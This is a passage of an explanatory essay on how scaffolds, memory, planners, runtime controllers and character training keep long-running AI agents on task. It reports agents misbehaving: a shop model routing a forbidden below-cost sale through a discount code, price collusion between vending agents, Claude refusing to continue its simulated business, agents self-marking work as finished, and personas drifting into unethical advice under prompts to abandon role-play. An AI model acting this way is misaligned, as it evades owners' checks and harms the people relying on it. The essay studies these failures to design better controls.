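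The individual cases fit the diagnosis better than the averages do. In one airline conversation, a customer claimed Gold status, but the records listed a regular member. The agent without memory paid compensation on the customer's word, while the agent with memory got a reminder to rely on the verified records. In another case, a reminder stopped the agent from changing a basic-economy ticket, which the airline's policy forbids. Both cases resemble the shop's rule about cost, because the agent had the information and was about to act against it.

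Reminders can also do harm. Wu and colleagues found cases where the memory agent presented a guess too confidently or raised a needless concern that led to extra checks. When they used the smaller Qwen3.5-27B as the memory agent without further training, the average reward on a set of terminal tasks fell from 0.709 to 0.693. Training raised it to 0.734, and the trained model then improved another agent's Terminal-Bench score from 37.6% to 41.1%.

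### Memories that pull the agent off course

All of this assumes that the retrieved memory is true and applies to the case. A false or irrelevant memory can cause the drift that the module is meant to prevent.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that stored finished tasks and retrieved similar ones as examples. The agents queried health records, planned a car's path and classified network attacks, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, a pattern Xiong and colleagues call experience-following. This is useful when the stored output was right, but the agent also tends to copy mistakes. The scaffold then stores the copies, so the agent has more bad examples to follow in later tasks. A shop agent that once sold a mug for $7 could treat that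 sale as a precedent, even though the goal in its prompt had not changed.

Agents that stored every task did worse than agents that kept a small, fixed set of correct examples. Accuracy on health records was 13.0% with everything stored and 16.9% with the fixed set. The driving agent succeeded 32.5% of the time with everything stored and 40.5% with the fixed set. Results on network attacks were almost the same for both.

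An agent's successes can mislead it too. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents that had used a tool successfully stopped checking its results. When the tool changed without notice, they reported failures as successes. When the documentation was incomplete, they did worse than agents with no experience. In the shop, an agent that has priced mugs correctly for two weeks might likewise never notice that the shipping charge has gone up.

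Some harmful memories have nothing to do with the task. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of a user's private habits and then assigned them professional work. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent has to choose between a quick and a comprehensive check before merging a large product catalogue. The researchers measured how often critical settings moved from the value the agent chose without memories to a worse one. Across 105 scenarios and eight models, the rate was 0.38 to 0.83 with these memories and 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones.

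The effect persisted when Mem0 and two other memory frameworks stored and retrieved the memories. The frameworks often removed the personal context, so a remark about novels could reach the model as a general preference for speed. In Llama 3.3 70B, whose internals the researchers could inspect, the memories shifted activations in the same direction as an explicit instruction to behave that way, so a remembered habit can act like an instruction even when nobody gave one.

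The rates describe a worst case, because Dabas and colleagues refined each scenario over four rounds to produce as much drift as possible. When they swapped in memories written for other scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed 85% of the effect, but GPT-5.4 showed only 41%. They also scanned 6,062 real tools and flagged 10% as susceptible. In a sample of 50 flagged tools, the same refinement process produced drift in 42, including one where the agent made a private code repository public. The experiment doesn't show drift building up during a run, because the memories were there from the start. A module that collects a user's preferences for months could cause that kind of gradual drift.

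Memories can also go out of date. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, simulated streams of 160 tasks in which the correct tool changed without warning. After a full reversal, the agent succeeded 21% of the time with a memory that only added entries and 31% with no memory. A fixed program made the choices, so the test shows how outdated memories affect an agent that follows them, but not how often a language model would follow them.

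Zhou and colleagues also give a condition for when memory does more harm than good. Let ξ be the probability that the module retrieves an outdated entry, η the probability that the agent then follows it, and b the benefit from entries that are still correct. Adding entries without removing any is worse than having no memory if

ξη > b

Suppose the shop's module retrieves an old mug price half the time, and the agent follows it in 60% of those cases. Outdated prices then spoil 30% of decisions, and the module does more harm than good unless its correct entries raise the success rate by at least 30 percentage points.

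### Choosing what to store and what to delete

Supporters of memory modules reply that careless storage causes these failures. A module should check an entry before storing it and remove it once it stops being true or useful.

Xiong and colleagues tested this. When the scaffold stored only correct results, accuracy on health records rose to 38.9%, three times the figure for storing everything, and the driving agent reached 50.9%. They then added two deletion rules. One removed records that the scaffold had rarely retrieved recently, and the other removed records that had led to poor results on average after several uses. With both rules, accuracy on health records was 42.9% and the memory shrank from 1,012 records to 248.

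The strict filter compared each output with the correct answer, which an agent at work usually doesn't have. When a language model judged the outputs instead, selective storage still helped on health records (31.4%), but the driving agent did worse than with its fixed examples (37.0% against 40.5%). Deleting records based on the same judge's verdicts cut accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%. The value of selection therefore depends on how accurate the check is. The shop could use its price check to vet records of sales, but it has no comparable check for how well the agent handled a complaint.

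To handle outdated facts, Zhou and colleagues' system files each memory under a key, such as "blue mug, wholesale price". When enough new evidence contradicts an entry, the system moves it to an archive, where the agent can't retrieve it but the owner can still inspect it. In the simulation, this raised success after the reversal to 95%. In a separate test, where DeepSeek-v4-Flash answered questions about updated facts, the system scored 89%, compared with 58% for a memory that only added entries. Replacing the old value also scored 89%, so the archive made no difference to accuracy there. On changing user preferences, a version with extra checks did no better overall than an agent with no memory. Accuracy was 4% on questions that required combining several facts.

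Keys also work better for prices than for goals. Two wholesale prices for the same mug plainly conflict. "Never sell below cost" and "look after our regulars" conflict only when a regular asks for a price below cost, such as $7 for a mug, and a program that compares entries by key would not detect that conflict.

*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) likewise recommends overwriting facts that change, such as addresses and schedules. When a module retrieves the old and new values together, agents sometimes average them, ask which is right or pick the old one. *AMBER* (2026) reports evidence against overwriting in web tasks. A memory that overwrote itself retained an error message after five steps in only 0.8% of runs. Agents using it repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for agents whose memory only added entries. A module can reconcile these findings by overwriting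 current values and keeping a running record of mistakes. The shop would replace the old mug price but keep the note about the faulty discount code.

Repeated rewriting by a language model is riskier. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested memories that a model repeatedly condensed into general lessons. They helped at first, then became less useful with more updates. On 33 tasks that the model could solve without memory, average accuracy was 58.5% with no memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. This selection understates memory's benefits because it excludes tasks the model could solve only with memory, but the drop between the first round and the tenth is still large.

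Deleting stored facts can also cause errors. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a method in which a model keeps, rewrites or deletes each of the five stored facts closest to a new statement. The model sometimes deleted facts about other subjects that the new statement didn't affect, and for 13% of facts no version remained among the search results. An agent updating its notes on prices could delete an owner's rule in the same way.

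Correcting an entry may also leave its consequences in place. If the agent planned a sale on the assumption that mugs cost $6.50, changing the recorded cost to $8 doesn't cancel the sale. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, address this by recording which beliefs and plans depend on which facts. Their system withdraws a plan when a fact it depends on no longer holds and nothing else supports the plan. They describe their results as initial evidence.

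Research has so far concentrated on storing and retrieving memories. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on agents that carry information between sessions. Of these, 269 involve retrieval, 66 involve forgetting and 27 involve rollback, which means undoing the effects of a bad memory. Most of the paper's searches targeted work on control and recovery, so the search method probably doesn't explain the imbalance.

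Ding and colleagues propose a test for whether an agent's experience is improving it. When performance gets worse, someone must be able to find the stored entry responsible, stop it from influencing the agent and undo whatever followed from it. In the case of the $7 mug, the shop's owner would need to find and remove both the precedent and any general lesson the agent had drawn from it. None of the 435 works reports how often that kind of recovery succeeds or what resources it takes.

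## The case for planners and controllers

A memory module can put the rule about cost back in the prompt, but the model still decides whether to follow it. Supporters of planners and controllers would have ordinary code make some of those decisions instead. They store the goal as program state, which is data that the code reads and acts on, such as a minimum price in a database. The code compares each offer with that minimum, so the rule holds even if the model forgets it or interprets it loosely. If the minimum is $8, the code rejects an offer of $7, even when a customer's repeated pleas for a discount have led the model to accept it.

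Planners and controllers protect against different failures. A planner breaks the goal into steps and tracks them, which helps when an agent loses its place or stops too early. A controller decides which proposed actions take effect, so it can stop an agent that is about to break a rule. ContextCov, the tool that improved coding agents' compliance by turning written rules into checks, works like a controller.

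### A planner that issues the steps

Planner-and-executor systems split the work between two agents, which may run on the same model. A typical cycle goes like this:

1. The planner reads the goal and the current situation and writes a list of steps. In the shop, these might be "find the full cost of every item", "reprice anything below cost" and "reorder the best sellers".
2. The scaffold stores the list as data, with a status for each step.
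3. The executor receives one step, along with the information it needs, and works on it in the usual agent loop.
4. The executor reports the result, and the scaffold updates the status.
5. If the step failed or the situation has changed, the planner revises the remaining steps. Otherwise the scaffold issues the next one.

The executor has a short task and little history, so there is less old text to pull it off course. The planner receives results instead of every customer message. But the executor has only the information that comes with the step. If the step is "Clear out the old mugs by Friday", the executor may sell them below cost unless the planner or the scaffold includes the owner's price limit.

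The scaffold can treat a stored plan as advice or enforce it. Mahmud, Dhurubo and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Thought and Action*, compared the two in a robot that takes commands in plain language. Without a plan, the model chooses an action aₜ in situation sₜ with probability π(aₜ | sₜ). With an enforced plan P,

π_meta(aₜ | sₜ, P) = 0 for every aₜ outside A_P(t)

where A_P(t) contains only the tool that the plan names for step t. The agent can't use any other tool unless it explicitly replans.

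The researchers tested four versions of the same system in simulated buildings, with 20 attempts per model and task. In the hardest task, the robot followed a user, memorised a landmark such as a red shelf, and had to find it again after some unrelated conversation. The success rates on that task were:

| Version | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 55% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
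| Temporary plan | 75% | 35% | 40% | 65% |
| Stored plan | 75% | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| Stored and enforced plan | 75% | 55% | 70% | 70% |

GPT-4o's entire gain came from a temporary plan, while the two GPT-OSS models gained most from enforcement of the stored plan. Across the three tasks, enforcement gave GPT-OSS-20B ten more successes in 60 attempts and GPT-4o one fewer. Mahmud and colleagues treat their results as suggesting a trend, because 20 attempts per task are too few to establish differences of this size.

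Their rule also restricts which tool the agent uses, but not how the agent uses it. If the shop's plan calls for the price-setting tool, the rule would allow the agent to set a price of $7.

Other studies have removed parts of larger systems. *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (2026) used ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, to test an agent with one memory that guides it through the stages of a task and another that constrains it to feasible actions. Without the guidance, the agent succeeded in 90.30% of tasks, and 12.98% of its actions were invalid. Without the feasibility constraints, it succeeded in 85.82% of tasks, and 26.33% of its actions were invalid. The full system did better than both, so the guidance and the constraints each contributed.

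*M-Plan* (2026) reports a similar experiment with Qwen3-32B on formal planning problems. The full system's success rate was 52.8%. Performance fell substantially when the researchers removed access to earlier plans, and it also fell when they removed the module that gives hints during planning. A good planner may therefore depend on a good memory module, though advocates often present the two as alternatives.

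### Proposals and checkers

A controller can leave planning to the model and check the finished plan. Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a well-known version, LLM-Modulo, in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). They doubted that the models of the time could plan reliably or verify their own work. Their framework therefore uses a model to guess candidate plans, translate them into a form checkers can read, and help people fill in incomplete requirements. External critics decide whether a plan is acceptable.

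*Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) applied this to travel planning:

1. The model receives the request and writes an itinerary.
2. A reformatter converts the itinerary to JSON, a structured format that programs can read, and stores it.
3. All the critics examine it. One critic might compare the total price with the traveller's budget.
4. If any critic finds a fault, a controlling program takes over and the model tries again.
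5. The loop ends when every critic accepts the plan or after ten rounds.

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) explains that this arrangement is sound if its critics are sound, meaning that any plan they all accept satisfies the requirements they check. Its completeness depends on the model, because the critics can only check plans the model proposes. A complete system can find a good plan whenever one exists.

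If each attempt has a probability q of passing every critic, independently of the others, the chance of success within ten rounds is 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰. This is about 65% if q is 10%, but zero if the model never proposes an acceptable plan. Useful criticism should raise q from one round to the next, so the formula is only a rough guide.

For the shop, a critic could reject any price list with an item below cost, however persuasive the model's reasons. Costs change during the month and customers keep making offers, so the critic would have to check every action the agent takes, not just the price list on day 1.

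### A runtime that commits the actions

*State-Aware Runtime for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, proposes a scaffold that keeps the official record of the agent's situation, which only the scaffold can change. The model only proposes actions. A simulator projects their likely consequences, evaluators discard the worse options, and the scaffold commits at most one action. It then compares the actual result with the prediction before the model plans again. Changes to goals and to the evaluators themselves must go through the same process, so an agent can't make a new definition of success permanent just by writing it down.

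In the shop, the runtime could store the owner's goal specification as a record that the model can read but only the owner can edit. Code would then enforce the specification's price limit (no sale for less than wholesale price plus shipping, after discounts) and its completion test.

On day 23, a regular customer offers $7 for a blue mug.

1. The runtime gives the model the customer's message, the specification and the mug's current cost, $6.50 plus $1.50 for shipping.
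2. The model proposes two actions: accept the offer, or reply with a price of $9.
3. The simulator calculates a loss of $1 if the agent accepts, and a profit of $1 if the customer agrees to $9.
4. The evaluators discard the sale at $7 because it breaks the limit.
5. Suppose the model requests the sale anyway, by combining a $9 price with a $2 discount code. The runtime calculates the final price, finds that it is $7 and refuses to commit the sale. It returns the reason, "final price $7.00, cost $8.00", and logs the attempt.
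6. The model sends the counter-offer, which the runtime permits. If the customer buys the mug and shipping turns out to cost $1.80, the runtime updates the cost to $8.30 for later checks.

The completion test works the same way. If the agent says on day 26 that it has finished, the runtime finds unshipped orders and continues the loop. The model could still waste the rest of the month, because the record doesn't make it good at running a shop.

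The State-Aware Runtime is a conceptual framework with a research agenda, but a related system has had a small deployment. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a scaffold that runs continuously and stores both tasks and larger goals that span several tasks. One agent breaks work into steps, and another tracks tasks and obstacles. During normal operation, the scaffold adds records without changing or deleting old ones, so its owner can trace a decision back through the log. It also combines program state with restated text by putting a summary of the agent's condition and planned work into every prompt.

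Springdrift checks incoming messages, tool calls and finished responses. Some checks are fixed rules, such as a list of people the agent may email. Others, including the check on every tool call, use a language model to score the risk. The shop's price check would need to be a fixed rule, like the email list, because a language model could misjudge a sale.

Brady ran one copy for one user over 23 days, 19 of them active. The scaffold recovered from 714 model timeouts and several crashes without manual intervention, and the agent kept track of conversations across email and the web. Brady calls this evidence anecdotal. It supports the claim that such a system can keep running and preserve its records, but it is much less informative about whether the agent would resist drift.

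### Feature lists and progress files

Anthropic has tested simpler forms of program state in software projects that last for hours. Its *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes two common failures of an agent building a copy of the claude.ai website over several sessions. The agent tried to do too much at once and ran out of context with a feature half finished. Later in the project, an agent starting a new session would look at the existing work and treat the project as finished.

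Anthropic's solution starts with an agent that turns the request into a file of over 200 features, all marked "failing". It also creates a progress log and a history of code changes. In *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Prabaker and Wilson (2026) explain that in each session after that, an agent reads the log, checks that the application still runs and picks one failing feature. It builds the feature, tests it in a browser and marks it "passing" if it works. New sessions start until no failing features remain.

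The feature list also serves as a completion test, so an agent with 40 failing features has an obvious reason to continue. But the agent edits the statuses itself. Prabaker and Wilson's team chose JSON because their models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file than an ordinary text document, though they still can. In a stricter design, the scaffold would run the tests and only it could mark a feature as passing.

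In March 2026, Anthropic published a comparison between a single agent and a harness with a planner, a builder and an evaluator. Both used Claude Opus 4.5 and received the same one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. The planner expanded the request into 16 features across ten rounds. Before each round, the builder and evaluator agreed on the criteria for finished work, and the evaluator then used the program to check whether it met them. One round had 27 criteria for the level editor alone.

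The single agent's program looked plausible, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The harness produced a game that the engineer could play, though it had some faulty physics and a wall too high to jump. The harness run also cost over 20 times as much, and Prabaker and Wilson put it at about six hours and $200.

Anthropic's engineer then tried to find which parts mattered. Simplifying the system drastically made it perform much worse, so the engineer removed one part at a time, now using Opus 4.6. The new model could build for over two hours without dividing the work into rounds. But without the planner, it started building too soon and produced a program with fewer features. The evaluator helped with work near the limit of the model's abilities but added unnecessary overhead on easier work.

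These tests used demonstration projects, and the engineer judged the results. They suggest that planning and independent checks can rescue an ambitious project. The planner's own contribution is hard to estimate because the full harness also included an evaluator and regularly reinserted the original specification into the other agents' sessions.

### Vending machines and a manager agent

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee and had to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. The scaffold was a basic loop that showed the model its last 30,000 tokens of history and gave it three databases for notes. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

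Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average final net worth was $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but its worst run ended at $476. Many failures began when an agent assumed that an order had arrived on the morning of its expected delivery date. The agent told a sub-agent to stock the machine, got an error because the goods weren't there yet, and got sidetracked instead of trying again later. In its shortest run, Sonnet also mistook ten days without sales for ten days of unpaid fees, which would have ended the simulation. It declared the business closed and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI.

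The simulation had the correct delivery status all along and blocked the agent from stocking goods that hadn't arrived, but the agent misinterpreted the block. A controller can therefore stop an impossible or forbidden action without putting the agent back on course. A clear explanation, such as "this order arrives this afternoon", might have helped. The scaffold also repeatedly prompted Sonnet to continue its mission, and Sonnet refused on the grounds that there was no business left to run.

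Backlund and Petersson tested GPT-4o mini with memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it performed worse with larger memories. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. They conclude that long inputs alone can't explain the failures. This fits the case for planners and controllers, but the experiment didn't test either one.

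Newer models do much better in simulated businesses. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the successor test lasts a simulated year, includes adversarial suppliers and failed deliveries, and scores agents on their final bank balance. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in a contest between agents with neighbouring machines. The models coordinated their prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum price it had suggested. A bank balance measures competence but wouldn't reveal the price-fixing or the undercutting. *AutoVend* makes the broader point that it is hard to tell from final outcomes why an agent succeeded or failed.

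Project Vend, the real shop in Anthropic's office, tested a supervisor directly. For the second phase, which it described in December 2025, Anthropic moved the shopkeeper to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, improved its tools, and added a manager agent called Seymour Cash. The manager set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently.

Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half after the manager arrived. But the manager approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it denied. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so the shop was still giving up revenue. The manager and shopkeeper sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". The shop did begin to make money, but Anthropic concluded that the manager hadn't helped much and might have been a hindrance.

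Anthropic gave more credit to procedures. The shopkeeper now had to research both price and delivery time before quoting either for a new product. Its inventory system also always showed what it had paid for each item, so it could see the cost when setting a price. These changes support the idea of adding structure around the model, but the research procedure was itself an instruction in a prompt. Purchases were controlled more strictly, because the shopkeeper had no access to a payment interface and had to go through a human to buy anything.

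Several things changed during the second phase, including the model, prompts and tools. Employees also grew tired of pressing for discounts. Project Vend therefore can't show how much any one change improved the shop's profits, though the manager's approval record is fairly direct evidence that this manager was lenient.

### No comparison at equal cost

No published study appears to have compared a restated goal, a memory module and a planner using the same model, tasks and number of tokens. Planners and evaluators often use many extra model calls, so without such a comparison it is unclear whether some of their benefit comes from the extra computation.

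One run of Anthropic's game-making harness used three agents for six hours. For the same price, the company could have made about 20 attempts with a single agent. If each attempt had a 10% chance of producing a playable game, the chance of at least one success would have been 88%. Someone would still have had to find the playable game, but that might have cost less than the harness run.

Mahmud and colleagues come closest to the missing comparison, since their four versions share a pipeline and differ in whether they make, store and enforce a plan. They did not equalise token use or include a version that only repeated the goal. *FlexA-Mem* (2026) compares memory designs under equal token budgets. On 147 tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday digital tasks, its method beat the strongest rival by 12.2% with a budget of 4,000 tokens. *TimeWarp* (2026) trains web agents on eight combinations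 of thinking, planning and memory text, so it varies what the model learns to write rather than the modules in the scaffold outside it.

A useful test in the shop would give each version of the agent the same model and the same total number of tokens for a month. One version would use its extra tokens to repeat the goal, another to retrieve memories and a third to plan. To avoid confusing stability with competence, the researchers would need to count sales below cost separately from profit.

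### Objections and replies

Storing a plan outside the model also preserves any mistakes in it. Wilson reported that Anthropic's early feature lists, which could contain hundreds of entries, forced later sessions to carry out bad design decisions. A plan can go out of date too, for example if a supplier closes after the planner has scheduled three more orders.

Anthropic's later planner therefore described what the product should do and left most technical decisions to the builder. More generally, supporters reply that a scaffold can keep the goal fixed while letting the planner revise the steps. The State-Aware Runtime would check its predictions after every action and replan accordingly. But an agent that can freely revise its plan might plan around a limit, so it is safer for the controller to enforce the limit independently of the plan.

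A program can only check requirements that someone has expressed in code. The shop's runtime can compare $7 with $8, but "look after our regulars" has no obvious formula. Programmers also can't anticipate every situation. In Project Vend, nobody had thought to write a check for onion futures. Both the shopkeeper and its manager were ready to agree on a fixed price for onions to be delivered in January when a member of staff told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

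Supporters can still turn part of a vague requirement into specific tests. For website design, Anthropic gave its evaluator four criteria, including originality and technical craft, with examples of how to score them. This approach was inadequate for a music program because the evaluator could operate the controls but couldn't hear the result, and the music was poor. Where no adequate test exists, a controller can refer the decision to a person, as Project Vend did with purchases. It can also block any unfamiliar kind of action until the owner approves it, although a cautious setting would generate many approval requests.

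Adding a second model doesn't guarantee an independent judgement. Anthropic attributed many of Seymour Cash's blind spots to the manager and shopkeeper running on the same underlying model. The company's software evaluator had a related problem in early runs, when it found real bugs, decided they weren't serious and approved the work.

Anthropic responded by giving the evaluator a separate role and adjusting its instructions over several rounds. Making a dedicated evaluator more sceptical was much easier than making the builder criticise its own work. The evaluator also had better evidence, because it clicked through the program instead of relying on the builder's account. In Project Vend, an agent that designed merchandise was more successful than the manager, which Anthropic attributes partly to the designer's clearly separate job. A second model is still less predictable than a price check,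 so code is the better choice for any rule it can enforce.

The most serious long-term objection is that better models may make all this scaffolding unnecessary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks early as it approached its context limit, so engineers had the scaffold start fresh sessions. Opus 4.5 did not do this, and the resets became "dead weight". Prabaker and Wilson also cite measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. With a minimal scaffold, Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed half of the tasks that take human experts about one hour, and Opus 4.6 completed half of those that take twelve hours.

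One reply is that better models make more ambitious scaffolds worthwhile. Anthropic's engineer expects useful combinations to change as models improve, but not to become fewer. *Language Models will be Scaffolds* (Zhang, 2026) predicts that the products people think of as language models will themselves contain scaffolds. A reported result on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, gives some support for this. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, claims that its harness enabled Claude Opus 5 to solve every level. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and it concerns skill at puzzles.

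A stronger reply distinguishes controls that help the model from permissions, which limit what it may do. Planning rounds and context resets compensate for weaknesses, so developers can remove them once the weaknesses disappear. Permissions don't depend on such weaknesses. Anthropic keeps passwords and access tokens outside the environment where Claude's code runs, and a separate program uses them on the model's behalf. The company prefers this to giving the model a token with limited powers, because a limited token would rely on an assumption about what Claude couldn't do with it. The shop's price check likewise enforces the owner's decision about which sales the agent may make, whether or not the model is bad at arithmetic or easy to persuade, and it takes almost no resources to run.

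## The case for training direction into the model

The price check stopped the shop agent from selling a mug for $7, but the model had proposed the sale and then tried to get it through with a discount code. Supporters of training would rather have a model that doesn't attempt such a sale. They argue that a goal file, a memory module or a planner can only steer tendencies that training has already produced, such as following system prompts and trying to please customers. Training changes the weights, which influence every action, including those in contexts that a reminder doesn't reach. Supporters therefore think an agent that has to keep its direction for a month must be trained to do so.

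### One character out of many

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, names a theory of how training gives a model its character and presents evidence for it. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text from books, websites and conversations. To predict what someone in a story will do next, it needs some representation of that person's beliefs and intentions, so it learns to simulate a huge range of characters, or personas. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly deal with. The researchers credit earlier writers with the idea.

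Some of the evidence comes from the side effects of training. Models trained to write insecure code have gone on to express a wish to harm humans. Marks and colleagues argue that a malicious character might supply insecure code that nobody had requested, so the training makes the Assistant more like such a character. The same examples no longer have this effect if the user's prompt requests insecure code, because a helpful programmer would also comply. Since many of the characters in a model's training text are human, the theory also accounts for an episode in which the model running Anthropic's office shop promised a customer a delivery in person and said it was wearing a blue blazer and red tie.

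If the theory is right, developers need to consider what each training example implies about the Assistant. Suppose a model has to keep its system prompt confidential. Rewarding it for claiming not to know the contents would favour a character that lies, so Marks and colleagues would train it to say that it can't reveal the contents. A shop agent could likewise learn to refuse discounts honestly or by inventing excuses, and if it learns to invent excuses, it might also lie to the owner.

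Researchers have not settled whether the Assistant accounts for all of a system's agency, which Marks and colleagues roughly define as having preferences about the future and acting on them. At one extreme, the underlying model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, the model has alien aims and plays the Assistant only to achieve them. Between these extremes, training might create a simple mechanism that switches personas, for example to keep users engaged, even though no single persona has that aim. The model might also simulate a story around the Assistant, perhaps one in which a helpful character is slowly corrupted.

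In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose the model's task. Heads meant a probability problem, one of the model's preferred tasks, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. Claude continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before post-training, the same model typically gave the two outcomes about equal odds across many versions of the test.

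The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues treat this as evidence against the view that post-trained models only predict text. But it could mean either that the underlying model has acquired preferences or that the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes. The difference matters for long runs because a well-designed character would be enough to keep an agent on course only if nothing else in the model were pursuing an aim.

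### Moving a character from the prompt into the weights

In character training, a developer writes a description of the character it wants and adjusts the model's weights until the model behaves that way without seeing the description. Anthropic's description, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), covers its general-access models, though some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. Marks and colleagues see the constitution partly as a new archetype for Claude to draw on, since fiction has many AI villains but few AIs that are comfortable with being modified or switched off. They cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to the pretraining text improved the finished assistant's behaviour, and adding descriptions of badly behaved AI worsened it.

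AI companies don't publish their full methods, but *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) provides an open version that works in three stages.

1. The researchers write about ten statements in the first person, such as "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously".
2. A teacher model answers a set of prompts with this constitution in its system prompt. The model in training answers the same prompts without it. A method called direct preference optimisation then adjusts the second model's weights to make answers like the teacher's more likely and answers like its own less likely.
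3. The partly trained model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations in which it plays both sides. The researchers train it further on these texts.

Training puts tendencies that the teacher model got from its prompt into the other model's weights. The researchers did this with three small models and 11 characters, including sarcastic, loving and deliberately misaligned ones.

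They then tried to make the models break character by adding instructions to 500 ordinary prompts, such as to ignore any role-play and answer as their real selves. A classifier tried to identify the intended character from each answer. Models given a character only in a system prompt often reverted to a generic helpful assistant. The researchers also tested activation steering, which pushes a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) in a chosen direction without changing its weights. Steering preserved the character much better than prompts did in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B but did poorly in Qwen 2.5 7B. Character training had the best average across the models.

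In another test, the original model gave the first answer in its usual manner, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The first two rows below show how well the classifier recognised the character in the second answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other rows show how often a judge model found the trained character's answers more coherent than the alternative.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
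|---|---|---|---|
| Character recognised, without the third stage | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Character recognised, with all three stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than a system prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |

Of the two tests, the follow-up is closer to the shop on day 23, when the history is full of replies that set a bad precedent. But the model had to recover from only one such reply, and the test compared two amounts of training and included no prompted character. The coherence results also need some caution because GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher and the judge, and may have scored answers like its own more highly. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as evaluators can introduce bias and circularity.

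Maiya and colleagues report no loss of general ability except in the misaligned character. Their scores mostly support this, although Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 54.7% to about 47% or 48% with the two benevolent characters they tested. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and none was tested as an agent. The tests also measured a character's manner more than its decisions, so a shopkeeper that sounded careful in every message could score well even if it sold mugs below cost.

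### How firmly the trained character holds

Characters defined only in a prompt tend to fade over long conversations. *Persistent Personas* (2025) describes tests of seven models, in which the assigned persona weakened most when the model also had a goal. As the persona faded, the model's answers became more like those it gave without one. This supports the case for training, because the models fell back on the character that training had given them.

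A model can also drift from that default character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer questions in 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and recorded their average activations in each. They subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the model's ordinary answers to get a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis indicates how close it is to its usual character.

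The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each subject. The models being tested stayed near the Assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but moved well away from it when the user described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message predicted fairly well where the next answer would fall on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but was a poor predictor of how far the model would move from its previous position (R² of 0.10). The models were therefore responding largely to what the user had just written.

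This also means ordinary requests can bring a model back. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B gave unethical advice after a user told it to play a broker of inside information. After several requests for plain explanations, it returned to the Assistant's usual range and refused a question about fake passports in half of its attempts.

Lu and colleagues tried to prevent such movement with activation capping, which corrects the activations whenever they fall below a minimum position on the axis:

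h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along it and τ is the minimum. If v has length 1, τ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2v to h, which raises the position to 5. If the position is already above 5, h does not change.

The main test used prompts that tell a model to adopt a harmful persona. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in the two models that received it, with no overall loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the capping settings based on these same tests, so the results may somewhat overstate the benefit. They also replayed conversations in which the models had encouraged a user's delusions or isolation. With capping,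 the models stopped doing so.

Capping supplements training; it is applied while a model runs and requires access to the model's internals. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant, and they want training methods that anchor models to it more deeply. They tested no frontier models and no models that used extended reasoning, and their users were simulated.

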